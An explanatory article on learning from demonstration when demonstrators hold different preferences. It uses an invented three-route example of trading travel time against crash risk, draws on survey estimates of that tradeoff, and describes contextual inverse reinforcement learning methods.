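# Learning from demonstration when demonstrators disagree about what good performance is

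## Learning from demonstrations, and what changes when there is no expert

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from records of people doing it. The records might be the turns a driver took on the way to work, or the motions of someone guiding a robot arm. The machine uses these records to build a rule for how to act, including in situations that nobody demonstrated.

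Learning from demonstration is appealing because people can often show what they cannot spell out. An engineer who wants a car to drive well could try to write a formula that scores following distance, speed and excessive lane changes, then have the machine search for behaviour that scores highly. People don't teach teenagers to drive this way, and Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, said that they could drive competently but could not confidently write such a formula.

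Most methods for learning from demonstration assume that the demonstrators are experts. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes demonstrations from a single expert as a standard way to build a dataset. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Imitating the Imperfect* that when the data come from many people, most methods still treat them as near-optimal experts of a similar standard. This does little harm when everyone wants the same result, but drivers choosing a route may want different things. Rogers, Fiechter and Langley built the route adviser in *A Route Advice Agent that Models Driver Preferences* on the premise that the desirability of a route depends on many factors and varies from driver to driver.

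### Three routes and two drivers

A demonstrator is a person or system whose behaviour the machine learns from, whether or not they are good at the task. A demonstration is one recorded performance, such as one trip from start to destination. The goal is to learn a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as turning left at a particular junction when heading for a particular destination. A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability.

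A feature is a measurable property of a route or action that people may care about, such as minutes of travel or crash risk. A preference weight is a number for how much a feature matters to one person. A route's total cost for that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Many papers use reward instead, which is this cost with the sign reversed.

Suppose a driver can take three routes to work. Route A takes 20 minutes and has a crash-risk score of 6, route B takes 23 minutes with a score of 3, and route C takes 30 minutes with a score of 1. The best route for the driver has the lowest weighted sum of minutes and crash risk. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which route that is, so the weight on minutes can stay at 1. The sum is then minutes plus λ times crash risk, where λ is the tradeoff rate, the number of minutes the driver would give up to avoid one unit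 of crash risk.

| Route | Minutes | Crash-risk score | Total cost | Cost at λ = 0.5 | Cost at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 20 + 6λ | 23 | 50 |
| B | 23 | 3 | 23 + 3λ | 24.5 | 38 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 30 + λ | 30.5 | 35 |

Moving from A to B adds three minutes and removes three units of risk, or one minute per unit. Moving from B to C adds seven minutes and removes two units, or 3.5 minutes per unit. So A is best for anyone whose λ is below 1, B for anyone between 1 and 3.5, and C for anyone above 3.5.

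Two invented drivers use these roads. The hurried driver has λ = 0.5 and takes A, while the cautious driver has λ = 5 and takes C. Neither is wrong, since each takes the best route by their own weights. One route dominates another when it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. No route here dominates another, because A is the fastest, C is the safest, and B is safer than A and faster than C. The features alone therefore don't determine which route is best. The three routes form the Pareto front, the set of options that no available option dominates.

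The possible error is to give one driver the other's route. Route A has a cost of 50 for the cautious driver, whose best route has a cost of 35. A person's regret for an option is how much worse it is than their best option, judged by their own weights. The cautious driver's regret on A is therefore 15, and the hurried driver's regret on C is 7.5.

### Copying the action

The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. An engineer splits each recording into pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation, as one would train a model to label photographs. The machine then takes whatever action the model predicts for its current situation. An early example was ALVINN (Pomerleau, 1988), a small neural network for road following that took images from a camera and a laser range finder as input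 and output the direction in which the vehicle should travel. Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images, and a later version learned from a human driver.

Behavioural cloning needs no model of how actions lead to new situations and no cost function, and Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, counted that simplicity as its chief advantage. But its errors can compound. A small mistake puts the machine in a situation the demonstrators never reached, where its predictions are worse and its next mistake is larger. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the usual bound, in which the machine's shortfall against the demonstrator is at most the prediction error times a factor that depends on the length of the task. In bad cases that factor can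 double with every step. The problem is worst in continuous control, such as moving an arm. It looks milder with a finite set of situations and actions, according to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), and a road map with a few turns at each junction is such a setting.

For route choice, a more important limit is that a cloned policy records which turns people took but not why. If the city closes a road or opens a bridge, the old turns may be useless, even though drivers feel the same about time and risk as before. Ziebart and colleagues also pointed out that when several noisy demonstrators supply the data, cloning generally learns only the action that most of them chose.

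### Working back to the costs

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way: it starts from behaviour and infers the costs or rewards that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as one of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In outline, a typical method goes like this:

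1. Choose the features, and assume that cost is a weighted sum of them.
2. Guess some weights.
3. Plan: find the behaviour that those weights favour.
4. Compare the features of the planned behaviour with the features of the demonstrations.
5. Change the weights to shrink the difference, and go back to step 3.

The output is a set of weights and a policy that plans with them. In principle, the policy can use a driver's weights, λ, to plan routes in a town the driver has never visited, which it could not do with a table of memorised turns.

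The trouble is that behaviour rarely pins the weights down. A driver who always takes route A could have any λ below 1. Setting every weight to zero also "explains" the trips, since every route then costs nothing and every choice is optimal. Abbeel and Ng dealt with this by giving up on recovering the weights and asking for something weaker, which later writers call feature matching. The learner's expected total of each feature must equal the demonstrators' average:

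E[feature k on the learner's trips] = average of feature k over the demonstrations, for every feature k.

Suppose the hurried driver records ten trips, eight on A and two on B after missed turns. The trips average 20.6 minutes and 5.4 units of risk. Any learner that matches these averages has the same expected cost as the driver, 20.6 + 5.4λ, whatever λ is. The learner therefore does as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, without learning what that standard is, but it does no better. At λ = 0.5 the cost is 23.3, compared with 23 for someone who never misses the turn.

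The argument assumes only that reward is a weighted sum of features, and it extends to approximate matches. Abbeel and Ng scaled the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, and showed that if the learner's and demonstrator's feature averages are within a distance ε of each other, their expected rewards differ by at most ε. Their algorithm reduces that distance in rounds. Each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, plans the best policy for those weights, and adds it to a list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The learner can then mix the listed policies, drawing one at random at the start of each trip, so that the mixture's feature averages come close to the demonstrator's. The number of rounds sufficient for this grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

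They tried this first on an artificial grid of 128 by 128 cells, where IRL needed far fewer demonstrations than three simpler methods that copied actions. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because they gave the learner the rules for how moves worked on the grid, and the true reward was a weighted sum of the features they supplied.

Their second experiment shows that "expert" in this mathematics means only the person whose reward weights define good performance. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned each style separately. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm appeared to reproduce all five, though this could only be judged by eye because there was no true reward to score it against. The weight on collisions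 was negative in the policy learned from the nice driving and positive in the policy learned from the nasty driving. These weights make sense, although the theory guarantees nothing about individual weights.

The guarantee depends on the demonstrators sharing one set of weights. As Ziebart and colleagues stated it in 2022, feature matching gives the learner the same average cost as the demonstrators under an unknown but fixed set of weights. If the demonstrators have different weights, the equation still holds for each person's weights taken separately. But under the hurried driver's weights, the learner matches the average cost of everybody's trips, including the cautious ones, and that can be much worse than the cost of the hurried driver's own trips.

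### A probability for every route

Feature matching leaves slack. On a real road network many different mixtures of routes share the same averages, and some of them favour particular roads for no reason that the data support. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the slack with a principle from statistics: among all the distributions over routes that match the averages, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When the roads lead where they are supposed to, with no random outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

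P(route) = exp(−cost) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the routes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost multiplies a route's probability by about 0.37. In the invented example the model gives the hurried driver an 82% chance of taking A, 18% for B and less than a tenth of a percent for C. For the cautious driver it gives C 95% and B 5%.

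The formula assigns probabilities to whole routes, unlike models that assign them turn by turn. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first road. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A turn-by-turn model that values each road only by its best continuation splits the first choice evenly, so the path with its own first road gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

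The learner fits the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. It computes the average features the model predicts under the current weights and compares them with the recorded averages. If the predicted trips carry more crash risk than the real ones, the weight on risk goes up. The process ends when the averages agree, so the fitted model also satisfies feature matching. A city map has too many paths to list, since their number grows exponentially with length, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, summing at each junction the exponentiated costs of all the routes from there to the destination.

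Transport researchers reached the same formula from a different starting point. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, reviewed both literatures and set out the conditions under which maximum entropy IRL and recursive logit, a standard model of route choice, give identical path probabilities. Each choice of road must lead with certainty to the expected place, the cost of a path must be the sum of the costs along it, and the driver must be certain to reach the destination. They also warned against reading too much into the match, because a model can reproduce the paths people take without recovering their preferences. For example, the randomness in the formula may represent things the driver cares about and the analyst has not measured, or it may represent the driver's limited precision. These two interpretations lead to different predictions when a toll or a closure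 changes the choice.

### Why two people's trips differ

Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the trips of 25 taxi drivers and called the result the drivers' collective utility function. Whether that is reasonable depends on why their trips differed, and there are three cases to distinguish.

In the first case, the demonstrators share a goal and differ in skill. Pan and colleagues model this by assuming a single optimal policy and giving each demonstrator an expertise level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given action of theirs came from that policy. The levels are unknown, and in one of their experiments they all lie between 0.05 and 0.15, so nearly all the data is poor, but there is still one optimal policy to look for. A model of this sort can describe the hurried and the cautious driver only as a better and a worse follower of the same policy.

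*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) separates skill from preference more carefully. It defines expertise as the ability to choose well by one's own objective, and models each person with weights for what they want and a separate "temperature" for how erratically they pursue it. In the route model, the temperature divides the cost before the exponential. When the temperature rises from 1 to 10, the hurried driver takes A on only 43% of trips, B on 37% and C, the safe road, on 20%, despite caring no more about safety than before. Inferring both the weights and the temperature from behaviour alone is hard.

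In the second case the demonstrators differ in what they want. In *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators*, da Silva (2009) imagined a married couple teaching a robot to drive their children to school, one parent an aggressive driver and the other a very passive one. Both prefer fewer crashes and a shorter ride. They disagree only about how much extra time a given reduction in danger is worth. Da Silva held that neither style could count as better in advance, and that picking one parent as the teacher would be unfair to the other. The two drivers on routes A and C disagree in the same way.

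In the third case, what one demonstrator wants changes with the context, or circumstances, of the trip. Tran and colleagues treat a traveller's choices as dependent on a context that includes the trip's purpose and the time of day. Their running example is a parent who must drop a child at school before a deadline and then get to work. The same person might drive with λ = 0.5 when alone and late, and with λ = 5 when the child is in the back seat. Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2022 that separate weights for each demonstration are more realistic than one fixed set, because people act on information that the model lacks. Context can also change the features without changing the weights, as when ice raises the crash risk of route A for everybody.

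"No single expert" means that demonstrators want different things, or that one demonstrator wants different things on different trips. The term excludes groups that share a goal and differ only in skill, even if no member performs well, because one policy would be best for all of them and cleaner data would bring the learner closer to it. Cleaner data would not help with the hurried and the cautious driver. If every missed turn were removed from their records, one would still take A and the other C, and B, the route in between, would not be the best choice for either.

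## How drivers trade travel time against crash risk

The two invented drivers had known tradeoff rates, but few real drivers could state theirs if asked. Transport researchers estimate these rates mainly to help governments decide how much to spend on safer roads. Their surveys give the most direct evidence on how large λ is and how much it varies.

### From choices to a rate

Researchers usually measure this trade-off with a stated-choice survey, in which people choose between pairs of hypothetical routes. Respondents don't have to state the rate at which they trade time against risk, because researchers infer it from their choices. Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022), in *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, surveyed 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Each respondent imagined driving alone for 50 km on a motorway and chose between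 two routes eight times. The hypothetical trips cost 5.50 to 10 euros and took 28 to 52 minutes. Out of 20 million trips a year on each route, 1 to 22 drivers died and 3 to 138 were seriously injured.

The researchers fitted a logit model, the exponential formula for route probabilities applied to two options, in which each feature's weight is a coefficient. The coefficients were −0.065 for a minute of travel and −0.074 for a yearly death. Dividing the second by the first gives a λ of 1.14 minutes per yearly death. Adding 1.14 minutes to each trip to avoid one death in 20 million trips adds up to about 43 years of travel time per death prevented.

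The ratio is more stable than the coefficients. When Schoeters and colleagues dropped the 1,137 respondents whose choices contradicted one another, every coefficient grew by about 70%, because the remaining people chose less erratically, but the ratio barely changed, to 1.11. The ratio also differs less between countries than the money values do. French respondents put the lowest money values on both lives and time, yet their ratio in minutes, 1.25, is the highest of the four countries, and the Belgian ratio, 1.04, is the lowest.

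The 1.14 may, however, be a product of the survey's design, because the levels went up in steps of 8 minutes and 7 deaths, and 8 divided by 7 is also 1.14. The researchers chose steps that earlier studies suggested were about equally important, so the match may mean that those studies were right. But respondents would have produced the same figure if they had simply treated one step of time as worth one step of risk, whatever the numbers were. They did not do this with money, where equal steps would imply 11.25 euros an hour and the estimate was 16.1. Schoeters and colleagues themselves recommend testing how sensitive such results are to the levels offered. An outside review, *Expertise zum Projektbericht VALOR*, judged the figures unsuitable for direct use in Germany's official calculations and called for experiments closer to people's actual trips.

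Researchers can avoid hypothetical questions by studying the routes drivers actually take, a method economists call revealed preference. They match GPS records to a map, list the other routes each driver could have taken, and fit the same kind of model. This method has two other problems. It assumes that drivers correctly understand very small differences in risk, as Schoeters and colleagues point out. Real roads may also offer too little contrast. Motorways are often both fast and safe, so many trips never force a driver to choose between speed and safety. The survey designers had this problem too. Only their lowest levels of death and injury were realistic, and they inflated the rest because real differences were too small to make people hesitate.

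### Letting the rate vary from person to person

A plain logit model gives everybody the same weights. A mixed logit model instead assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution, and estimates that distribution. Suppose that λ is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 in the choice between the invented routes B and C. The logit formula gives probabilities of 99%, 73% and 5% for choosing B, and the mixed model averages them to 59%. In practice, researchers average over hundreds or thousands of draws from a continuous distribution.

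Repeated choices reveal the spread. If everyone had an independent 59% chance of taking B each time, 35% of people would take it twice in a row. In the mixed model 51% do, because someone who took B once probably has a low λ and will take it again. This pattern is much easier to detect in a survey with several questions per person than in one with a single question each.

A latent-class model replaces the continuous spread with a few types of people and estimates each type's weights and share of the population. Suppose half of all drivers are like the hurried driver (λ = 0.5) and half are like the cautious one (λ = 5). Offered B and C, the hurried type almost always chooses B, while the cautious type chooses it about 5% of the time. One choice of B therefore raises the probability that a driver is the hurried type from 50% to 95%, and more choices from the same driver make the type easier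 to identify.

The analyst must choose the shape of the distribution in advance for one model and the number of types for the other. These choices affect how the estimates should be interpreted.

### What the surveys found

Rizzi and Ortúzar (2003), in *Road Safety Valuation under a Stated Choice Framework*, analysed three surveys from Chile. The first asked 342 drivers about Route 68, between Santiago and Valparaíso, and the second asked 94 drivers about Route 5, between Santiago and Rancagua. Each respondent made nine choices between routes that differed in toll, travel time and number of fatal accidents a year. The third was an internet survey of more than 300 people about work-related trips in the city. The table below gives the rates implied by the mixed logit models, first per event on the survey card and then per one-in-ten-million chance of death on a trip, calculated using the traffic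 on each road.

| Survey | Risk shown to respondents | Minutes given up per yearly event | Minutes per one-in-ten-million chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeters and colleagues, motorways | Driver deaths | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Rizzi and Ortúzar, Route 68 | Fatal accidents | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Rizzi and Ortúzar, Route 5 | Fatal accidents | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Rizzi and Ortúzar, city trips | Fatal accidents | 1.5 | 0.5 |

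The last column allows only a rough comparison, because the Chilean figures count everyone killed in a crash and the European ones count only drivers. Even so, the averages differ by a factor of almost five.

Differences between individuals are larger. In the European survey, 13.1% of respondents always took the fastest route, and 9.3% always took the one with the fewest deaths. These figures exclude the 5.6% of people who failed a basic check, a pair in which one route dominated the other. Including those who always chose by cost or by serious injuries, a third of respondents used a single feature throughout. Nearly half of that third said they would keep to their feature even if the route were much worse on the others. No finite λ describes such a person exactly, although a very high or very low λ would predict the same answers.

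Schoeters and colleagues removed most of these people before fitting their main model, which may hide some of the disagreement. The distribution they chose for the weight on deaths hides more. It is a triangle from zero to twice the mean, so the mean alone fixes its width and the model could not fit a wider spread. Rizzi and Ortúzar used a distribution with a free width and found a much wider spread. On both highways, the standard deviation of the weight on accidents was about one and a half times its mean. Taken literally, this implies that some drivers prefer more accidents. I read it as a sign of wide disagreement and a poor choice of distribution, because the model could not widen the spread upwards without also extending it below zero.

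Kavta, Azadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes*, avoided that problem by using a distribution that cannot cross zero. They surveyed 202 food delivery riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen, most of them on bicycles or e-bikes. The riders chose between a short route they knew and a longer one, recommended by the delivery app, with a 20% to 80% lower chance of a crash or near miss. On average, they would ride 1.85 minutes longer for each 10% reduction. But the distribution is skewed, and the published coefficients imply that the median rider would add only about 0.8 minutes, while the least willing tenth would add under 0.2 and the most willing tenth over 4. The width of this range is uncertain because the sample is small and the estimated spread in the weight riders put on safety is imprecise. Still, these estimates suggest that the tenfold difference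 between the invented drivers' rates is not exaggerated.

Some of the variation is related to age and gender. Rizzi and Ortúzar report that women tend to pay more for safety and young people less. In the delivery survey, riders under 35 were also less inclined to take the safer route, but gender made no detectable difference.

### How far apart the fastest and safest routes are

These disagreements matter only if drivers can choose between a faster route and a safer one. *Developing AI-driven Safe Navigation Tool* (Das, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 study by Sohrabi and Lord of the routes that navigation apps suggest. The fastest route was not necessarily the safest, and taking a route that was 8% slower could reduce the likelihood of a crash by 23%. One reason is that apps sometimes save time by sending drivers along local roads with poor geometry, few markings and more pedestrians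 and cyclists.

The evidence is mixed on whether drivers would accept that exchange, which adds 2.4 minutes to a 30-minute trip. The average delivery rider would give up about 4.3 minutes for a 23% reduction in risk, and the median rider about 1.9. The European motorway survey suggests drivers would accept much less delay. At its average rates, they would give up about 1.6 minutes to remove the entire realistic risk of death and serious injury from a 50 km trip, and so about 20 seconds to remove 23% of it. The two figures need not agree, because cyclists in traffic face more danger than motorway drivers and the riders' percentage included minor crashes and near misses. But the riders also saw a percentage with no baseline, and a 23% cut can sound substantial even when the original risk is very small.

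Such comparisons require an estimate of the crash risk on each stretch of road. The simplest method divides the number of past crashes by the amount of traffic. Dividing by traffic is essential because a road with 14 crashes a year and 100,000 vehicles a day has fewer crashes per vehicle than one with 2 crashes a year and 10,000 vehicles a day. Because the chance of a crash on any one stretch is tiny, the risks of successive stretches can be added to give the risk of a route.

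Crashes are so rare that a short stretch of road may have none for years without being safe, so engineers often predict them from traffic and road design. In *Risk-based Approach for Vehicle Route-choice with Interacting Objectives*, Sahnoon, de Barros and colleagues (2018) divided three routes between the University of Calgary and the city's airport into 296 links. Predicted crashes ranged from 1.36 to 14.83 per link per year. Because a crash also causes delay, they tested whether a weighted sum of the objectives is too simple. Adding terms for interactions between objectives doubled the total cost of the best route but didn't change the ranking of the three routes, which is mildly reassuring for methods that rely on weighted sums.

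Das and colleagues used machine learning to score risk from Texas crash records combined with data on roads and weather. Other researchers use more frequent events as proxies for crashes. A team at the University of British Columbia (UBC) used ten drones over central Athens to record vehicles' positions, speeds and accelerations, identified near misses, and predicted crash risk from them in real time, according to UBC's *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers*. Hard braking, which phones and connected cars can record, is a similar proxy. Researchers can estimate risk sooner from proxies than from crash counts, but proxies can mislead. For example, drivers also brake hard in dense, slow traffic, where a collision may do little harm.

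### The risk that drivers believe in

Even a perfect measurement of crash risk would not show how drivers perceive that risk. Rizzi and Ortúzar doubted that people think about road safety in probabilities. They argued that drivers judge how safe a road is from driving it and from news of crashes, so they put accident counts on their survey cards.

Presenting risk as accident counts complicates their main finding that people pay more to remove a given risk on a more dangerous road. Drivers on Route 68 and Route 5 valued one fewer fatal accident a year nearly equally, at about 0.28 and 0.34 dollars per trip in the simpler logit model. Route 5 carries more traffic and has fewer deaths per accident, so one accident a year there represents half as much risk per trip as on Route 68. Converting accidents into probabilities therefore doubles the apparent value of safety on Route 5, even if drivers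 were thinking only about the number on the survey card. The finding may still be right, but these surveys cannot separate it from the effect of the conversion.

Ito, Terra and colleagues (2026) measured perceived safety directly in *Perceived traffic safety's impact on cycling route choice with street-level images*, using a computer vision model to score how safe streets look from a bicycle. Cyclists would accept 64 extra seconds of travel for a one-step improvement on a scale from very unsafe to very safe, after controlling for other visible features of the street. This figure applies only to how safe a street looks, and a street that looks safer does not necessarily have fewer crashes.

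A machine that learns from drivers' routes can mistake a false belief about risk for a preference. Suppose the cautious driver, with λ = 5, wrongly believes that route A has a crash-risk score of 2. By this driver's reckoning, A totals 30, less than C at 35 or B at 38, so the driver takes A. A learner that uses the measured score of 6 will infer that λ is below 1, as if the driver were hurried rather than misinformed. It will then recommend risky routes that the driver would refuse if told the facts.

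### When circumstances change

Time pressure is the best-documented influence in these surveys. Delivery riders who felt pressure to be on time were more likely to choose the shorter route, by about as much as if the safer route had been 3.5 minutes longer. Riders with less than a year's experience were more likely to choose the safer route, by the equivalent of roughly 2.8 minutes, though that estimate is less certain. Neither result shows that λ changed, because in the model used by Kavta and colleagues both influences shift the appeal of the safer route by a fixed amount, whether it removes 20% of the risk or 80%. The safer route was also always the one suggested by the app, and the shorter route was always the familiar one, so experienced riders may have trusted their own knowledge over the app.

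Drivers seem to put more weight on safety, λ, when they carry passengers. Schoeters and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this, and told their respondents to imagine travelling alone so that the answers would reflect only the driver's own risk. The effects of weather and darkness are harder to interpret, because they can raise crash risk, as ice does, without changing λ. The review by Das and colleagues links both to crash risk. A learner can tell a riskier road from a more cautious driver only if its crash-risk feature changes with lighting and weather.

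Trip purpose ought to affect how drivers trade time against risk, but the surveys are poorly designed to show this within one person. Schoeters and colleagues gave each respondent one purpose, such as commuting or a holiday, for all eight choices. The Chilean surveys asked different people about different trips. The surveys don't have the same driver choose between the same routes on both a school run and a late drive to work, so a difference between trips could be due to differences between the people who make them.

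### Risk to other people

A route also exposes other people to risk. A shortcut through a residential street may save the driver two minutes and barely increase their own danger, while making the street more dangerous for children who cross it. The motorway survey deliberately excluded risk to others by describing the risk as that of being hit by another driver. Its λ therefore measures only the value respondents put on their own safety, not on a pedestrian's.

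People's routes may also not reflect what they want from the road system. In *The consumer-citizen duality*, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee give ten reasons why people prefer safety as citizens and speed as drivers. For example, someone can take a shortcut every morning and still vote to close it to through traffic. If a learner's features include only the driver's travel time and crash risk, it can reproduce that person's routes accurately without accounting for pedestrians.

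## Learning a tradeoff that changes with the situation

When a driver takes a different route on an icy morning, a learner has to work out what the ice changed. It may have changed the features, because the same road is now more dangerous. It may have changed the weights, so that the driver accepts more extra minutes to avoid the same risk. Or it may have pushed a feature past the level at which the driver starts to care about it. All three can produce the same route that morning, but they lead to different predictions for later trips.

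### What ice can change

Take a driver with a constant tradeoff rate of λ = 1.5, and suppose that ice triples the crash-risk score of every route.

| Route | Minutes | Risk, dry | Cost, dry | Risk, ice | Cost, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 29 | 18 | 47 |
| B | 23 | 3 | 27.5 | 9 | 36.5 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 31.5 | 3 | 34.5 |

The driver takes B on dry roads and C on ice, with the same λ. But a learner that uses the dry-road scores all year will infer that λ exceeds 3.5 on icy days, because under those scores only a driver with λ above 3.5 would take C.

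On these roads the mistake does no harm at first, since tripling λ has the same effect on cost as tripling the risk. It does harm when freezing weather no longer raises the risk. Suppose the city salts the roads one freezing morning and the risk scores return to their dry values. The driver goes back to B, but a learner that has settled on λ = 4.5 for freezing days still recommends C, which gives the driver a regret of 4.

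With the right scores, the icy trip helps narrow the range for λ. On ice, moving from B to C adds seven minutes and removes six units of risk, so choosing C implies a λ above about 1.17. The dry trip had already placed λ between 1 and 3.5, so the two trips together place it between about 1.17 and 3.5.

Thresholds cause a different error. A driver might ignore any risk score up to 3 and count only the excess. On dry roads, B and C both seem safe to them and B is faster, so they never take C, however high their λ. A learner that multiplies raw scores by a weight would estimate λ to be between 1 and 3.5, even if its true value were 20. On ice, B's score rises to 9 and C's only to 3, and the same driver switches to C.

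### One driver or two

The weights can also change while the scores stay fixed. A driver with λ = 0.5 in dry weather and λ = 5 on ice takes A on dry days and C on icy ones. The hurried driver and the cautious driver together produce the same record, with some trips on A and some on C. If nobody recorded the weather or who was driving, no method can tell these two cases apart, however many trips it has. A route planner would still need the weather in the first case and the driver's identity in the second.

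Labeling each trip with the driver's name would show whether the same driver took both routes. Weather labels would help less. If every trip on A was dry and every trip on C was icy, the likelier explanation is one driver who changes routes with the weather, but two drivers who happened to go out on different days would produce the same pattern.

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) proved that this ambiguity can make the best possible policy indistinguishable from the worst. The learner can observe the context when it acts, but the context is missing from its demonstrations. If the context affects what the demonstrator wants but not where actions lead, and nobody knows how often each context occurred in the data, the two policies can leave identical records. Route choice fits these conditions, since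 a road leads to the same place in any weather.

For example, if half of the changeable driver's recorded trips use A and half use C, the driver may have taken A on dry days and C on icy ones, or the reverse. With equal numbers of dry and icy days, both policies give the same totals. The reversed policy would give this driver the worst of the three routes every time, with a regret of 7.5 on dry days and 15 on icy ones. Common sense rules out the reversal for ice, but it's less help with contexts such as the errand or the hour. Knowing how common each context was can also rule it out. If 70% of trips used A and 70% of days were dry, the reversed policy doesn't fit the totals.

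Tennenholtz and colleagues also found a case in which missing context does no harm. If context affects where actions lead but not the reward, every policy that matches the record is optimal, as long as the data covered every context the learner will meet.

Missing context can also make a learner fail at a task that the demonstrator does perfectly. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns and a learner that has only visual data. In one version, every policy based on what the learner can see earns an average reward of 0.5, while the driver earns 1.

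A learner can sometimes work out the context during an episode. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner that uses the episode's history can eventually match the expert if the history reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. But the learner has to practise in the environment, and methods that learn only from fixed recordings struggle. A single car trip may also be too short to recover from an early mistake, because a driver who joins the wrong motorway may not be able to leave it for miles.

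Another approach infers the context from the demonstrator's choices. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), each context has a strict order of priorities, such as safety first and speed only to break ties. The method calculates the probability of each context given the expert's actions and the rewards that followed. It assumes that the learner already knows everything else about the problem. A learner could likewise tell from a trip on C that the road was icy, but only if it already knew both of the changeable driver's values of λ.

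### Weights that depend on context

When the context is on record, a learner can replace the fixed weights with a rule that computes them from the context. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, called this contextual IRL. In their basic version, the context is a list of numbers that add up to 1, and the weights are an average of several base sets:

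weights = c₁ × (base set 1) + c₂ × (base set 2) + …

For the changeable driver, the dry set weights minutes at 1 and risk at 0.5, and the ice set weights them at 1 and 5. If half the road is icy, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5, so λ is 2.75. The learner then recommends B, which this driver has never taken. This prediction could be wrong, since some drivers treat a little ice as seriously as a lot.

Training follows the same loop as ordinary IRL, except that the learner computes the weights for each trip's context and adjusts each base set in proportion to its share in that context. Suppose the learner plans A on an icy day, but the driver took C. The learner raises the weight on risk and lowers the weight on minutes, but only in the ice set. On a half-icy day, it would adjust both sets by half as much.

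The learner tries to minimise how much its planned routes outscore the demonstrated ones under its current weights. Because the weights are linear in the context, this loss is convex, so gradual adjustment cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Belogolovsky and colleagues also showed that the learner needs only one demonstration per context if it sees enough contexts.

An engineer could instead treat each combination of place and weather as a separate situation and run ordinary IRL, but the planning problem then grows with the number of contexts. On a 12-cell grid, this approach took longer to run as contexts were added, while the running time of contextual IRL stayed flat.

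The researchers next simulated a three-lane highway where the context determined the priorities among speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. For example, an ambulance might leave the road to go faster, while a bus would put safety first. The learner watched simulated drivers who drove optimally for their contexts, and it performed well in contexts not included in its training.

A test on simulated sepsis treatment compared contextual IRL with behavioural cloning. The context was a patient's fixed characteristics, such as age, and the cloned policy received it as an extra input. That policy matched the demonstrator almost perfectly on the training data but did poorly on new patients until the training set became large. Contextual IRL did about equally well on training patients and new ones, even with little data. It often chose different treatments from the demonstrator but still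 earned nearly the same reward.

These results favour contextual IRL partly because the researchers built the simulator to satisfy the method's assumptions, with demonstrators who were optimal for their contexts. The method still performed well when they made the weights a nonlinear function of context and fitted them with a neural network. The true reward was unknown for the records of real clinicians, so they could measure only how often the learner chose the same treatment as the clinician.

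Choices may vary even when the context is fully described. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) therefore uses the context to predict a distribution of road costs. The learner draws costs from this distribution, finds the lowest-cost route for each draw, and adjusts the distribution until the share of routes using each stretch of road matches the observed share. The method was tested on simulated ridesharing, where a company assigns drivers to riders without knowing which routes the drivers will take. In unseen contexts, the squared error in the expected cost of the assignments was 1.6 to 25 times smaller than with the leading alternatives that also planned for risk.

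### Reshaping the features first

Learning new weights for each context may be wasteful if people's priorities hardly change. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) makes this argument using the example of a robot arm in a kitchen. The arm can pass straight over the stove when it is off but should keep its distance when it is hot. The person values safety over speed in both cases, and only the importance of distance from the stove changes.

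Their method adds a step between the features and the weights. A calibrated feature takes a raw feature together with the rest of the situation and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted values:

reward = w₁ × g₁(feature 1, situation) + w₂ × g₂(feature 2, situation) + …

Each g is a small neural network. It can represent a threshold as well as a change of scale, and it has to learn from the data which parts of the situation matter.

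For the invented routes, g could turn a dry-road risk score and the weather into an icy-road score. A learner could learn this adjustment from one driver's trips and apply it to another driver. With tripled risks, the hurried driver's costs at λ = 0.5 become 29 for A, 27.5 for B and 31.5 for C, so the learner would predict that the hurried driver switches from A to B on ice, without having seen that driver in those conditions.

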